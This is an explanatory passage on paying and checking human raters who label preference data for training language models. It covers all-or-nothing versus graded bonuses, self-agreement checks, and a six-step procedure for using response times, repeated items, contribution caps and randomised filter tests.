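A company can pay a bonus to workers who pass a accuracy check, but workers may then do only enough to pass. Suppose the bonus requires workers to answer 80% of the gold questions correctly. With 10 questions, a worker needs a true accuracy of about 88% to have a 90% chance of the bonus, because bad luck can easily lead to an extra mistake or two. With 1,000 questions, about 82% is enough. Measuring accuracy more precisely therefore lets workers make less effort, unless the company raises the required score.

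*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of all-or-nothing bonus with one that rises steadily with measured quality. For each bonus, it calculates how far the company falls short of the best result it could get if it observed effort directly. Quadrupling the number of checks reduces this shortfall to about a quarter of its original size under the steadily rising bonus, but only to a little under half under the all-or-nothing one. These results assume that workers know how effort affects their pay and respond rationally, which is plausible for experienced raters but less so for people who have never been told how the company measures them.

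The same paper describes expert checks as the industry's usual method and proposes checking whether annotators agree with themselves. For matters of taste, self-agreement can require far fewer checks. Suppose attentive people agree with an expert 73% of the time but always repeat their own earlier choice. For a worker who pays attention 80% of the time, estimating attention with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 410 expert checks but only about 23 repeated comparisons. If attentive people repeat their choice only 90% of the time, it would take about 45 repeats. The developer still needs some gold questions to catch workers who give default answers.

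### A procedure for checking speed and volume

A developer can use working times to decide where to look for problems without treating speed as proof of poor work:

1. Log active time. The page should pause its timer when the worker switches tabs or stops interacting for a while, and it should record waiting time for the chatbot separately. It should also record when the worker makes the main choice, before any follow-up questions. Pay and rankings shouldn't depend on these times, or workers will start to manage them.

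2. Compare like with like. Divide each time by the median for the same item, or for items of the same type and similar length if few people saw it. Then compare the result with the worker's own usual pace on that type of task. A rater who normally takes 6 minutes on medical questions and suddenly takes 1 deserves a closer look than one who always takes 3.

3. Use extreme speed to trigger a check. Someone who judges 1,000 words in 40 seconds has probably not read them all, but may have spotted a decisive error in the first line. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise recommend reviewing unusually fast answers. The developer should also give the same check to a random sample of workers with ordinary times. If 30% of fast workers fail and 28% of the others do too, speed isn't a useful warning sign for that task.

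4. Verify the work with gold questions where a clear answer exists, and with repeated items where it doesn't. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. At that rate, a worker must label 300 to 400 items before there are enough repeats to judge them, so people with low volume need a higher rate at first.

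5. Cap each worker's share of the training data. If nobody supplies more than a share *c* of the labels, the sum of the squared shares can't exceed *c*, so the dataset is worth at least 1/*c* equal contributors. A cap of 2% guarantees the equivalent of 50. For questions with right answers, where a cap might discard the best worker's labels, the developer can instead keep them and check whether the worker's mistakes follow a pattern.

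6. Test every filter before using it. Count how many majority labels it changes, and on which topics. Then train one reward model on all the data, one on the filtered data and several on datasets from which the developer has removed the same number of labels at random. The random versions are essential, because in the MultiPref experiment even meaningless time rankings seemed to help on one test. Judge the models on gold questions and on comparisons from people who supplied no training data, as OpenAI did with its second group of contractors, and don't apply the filter to those people's answers. If removing fast labels does no better than removing labels at random, keep the fast labels.
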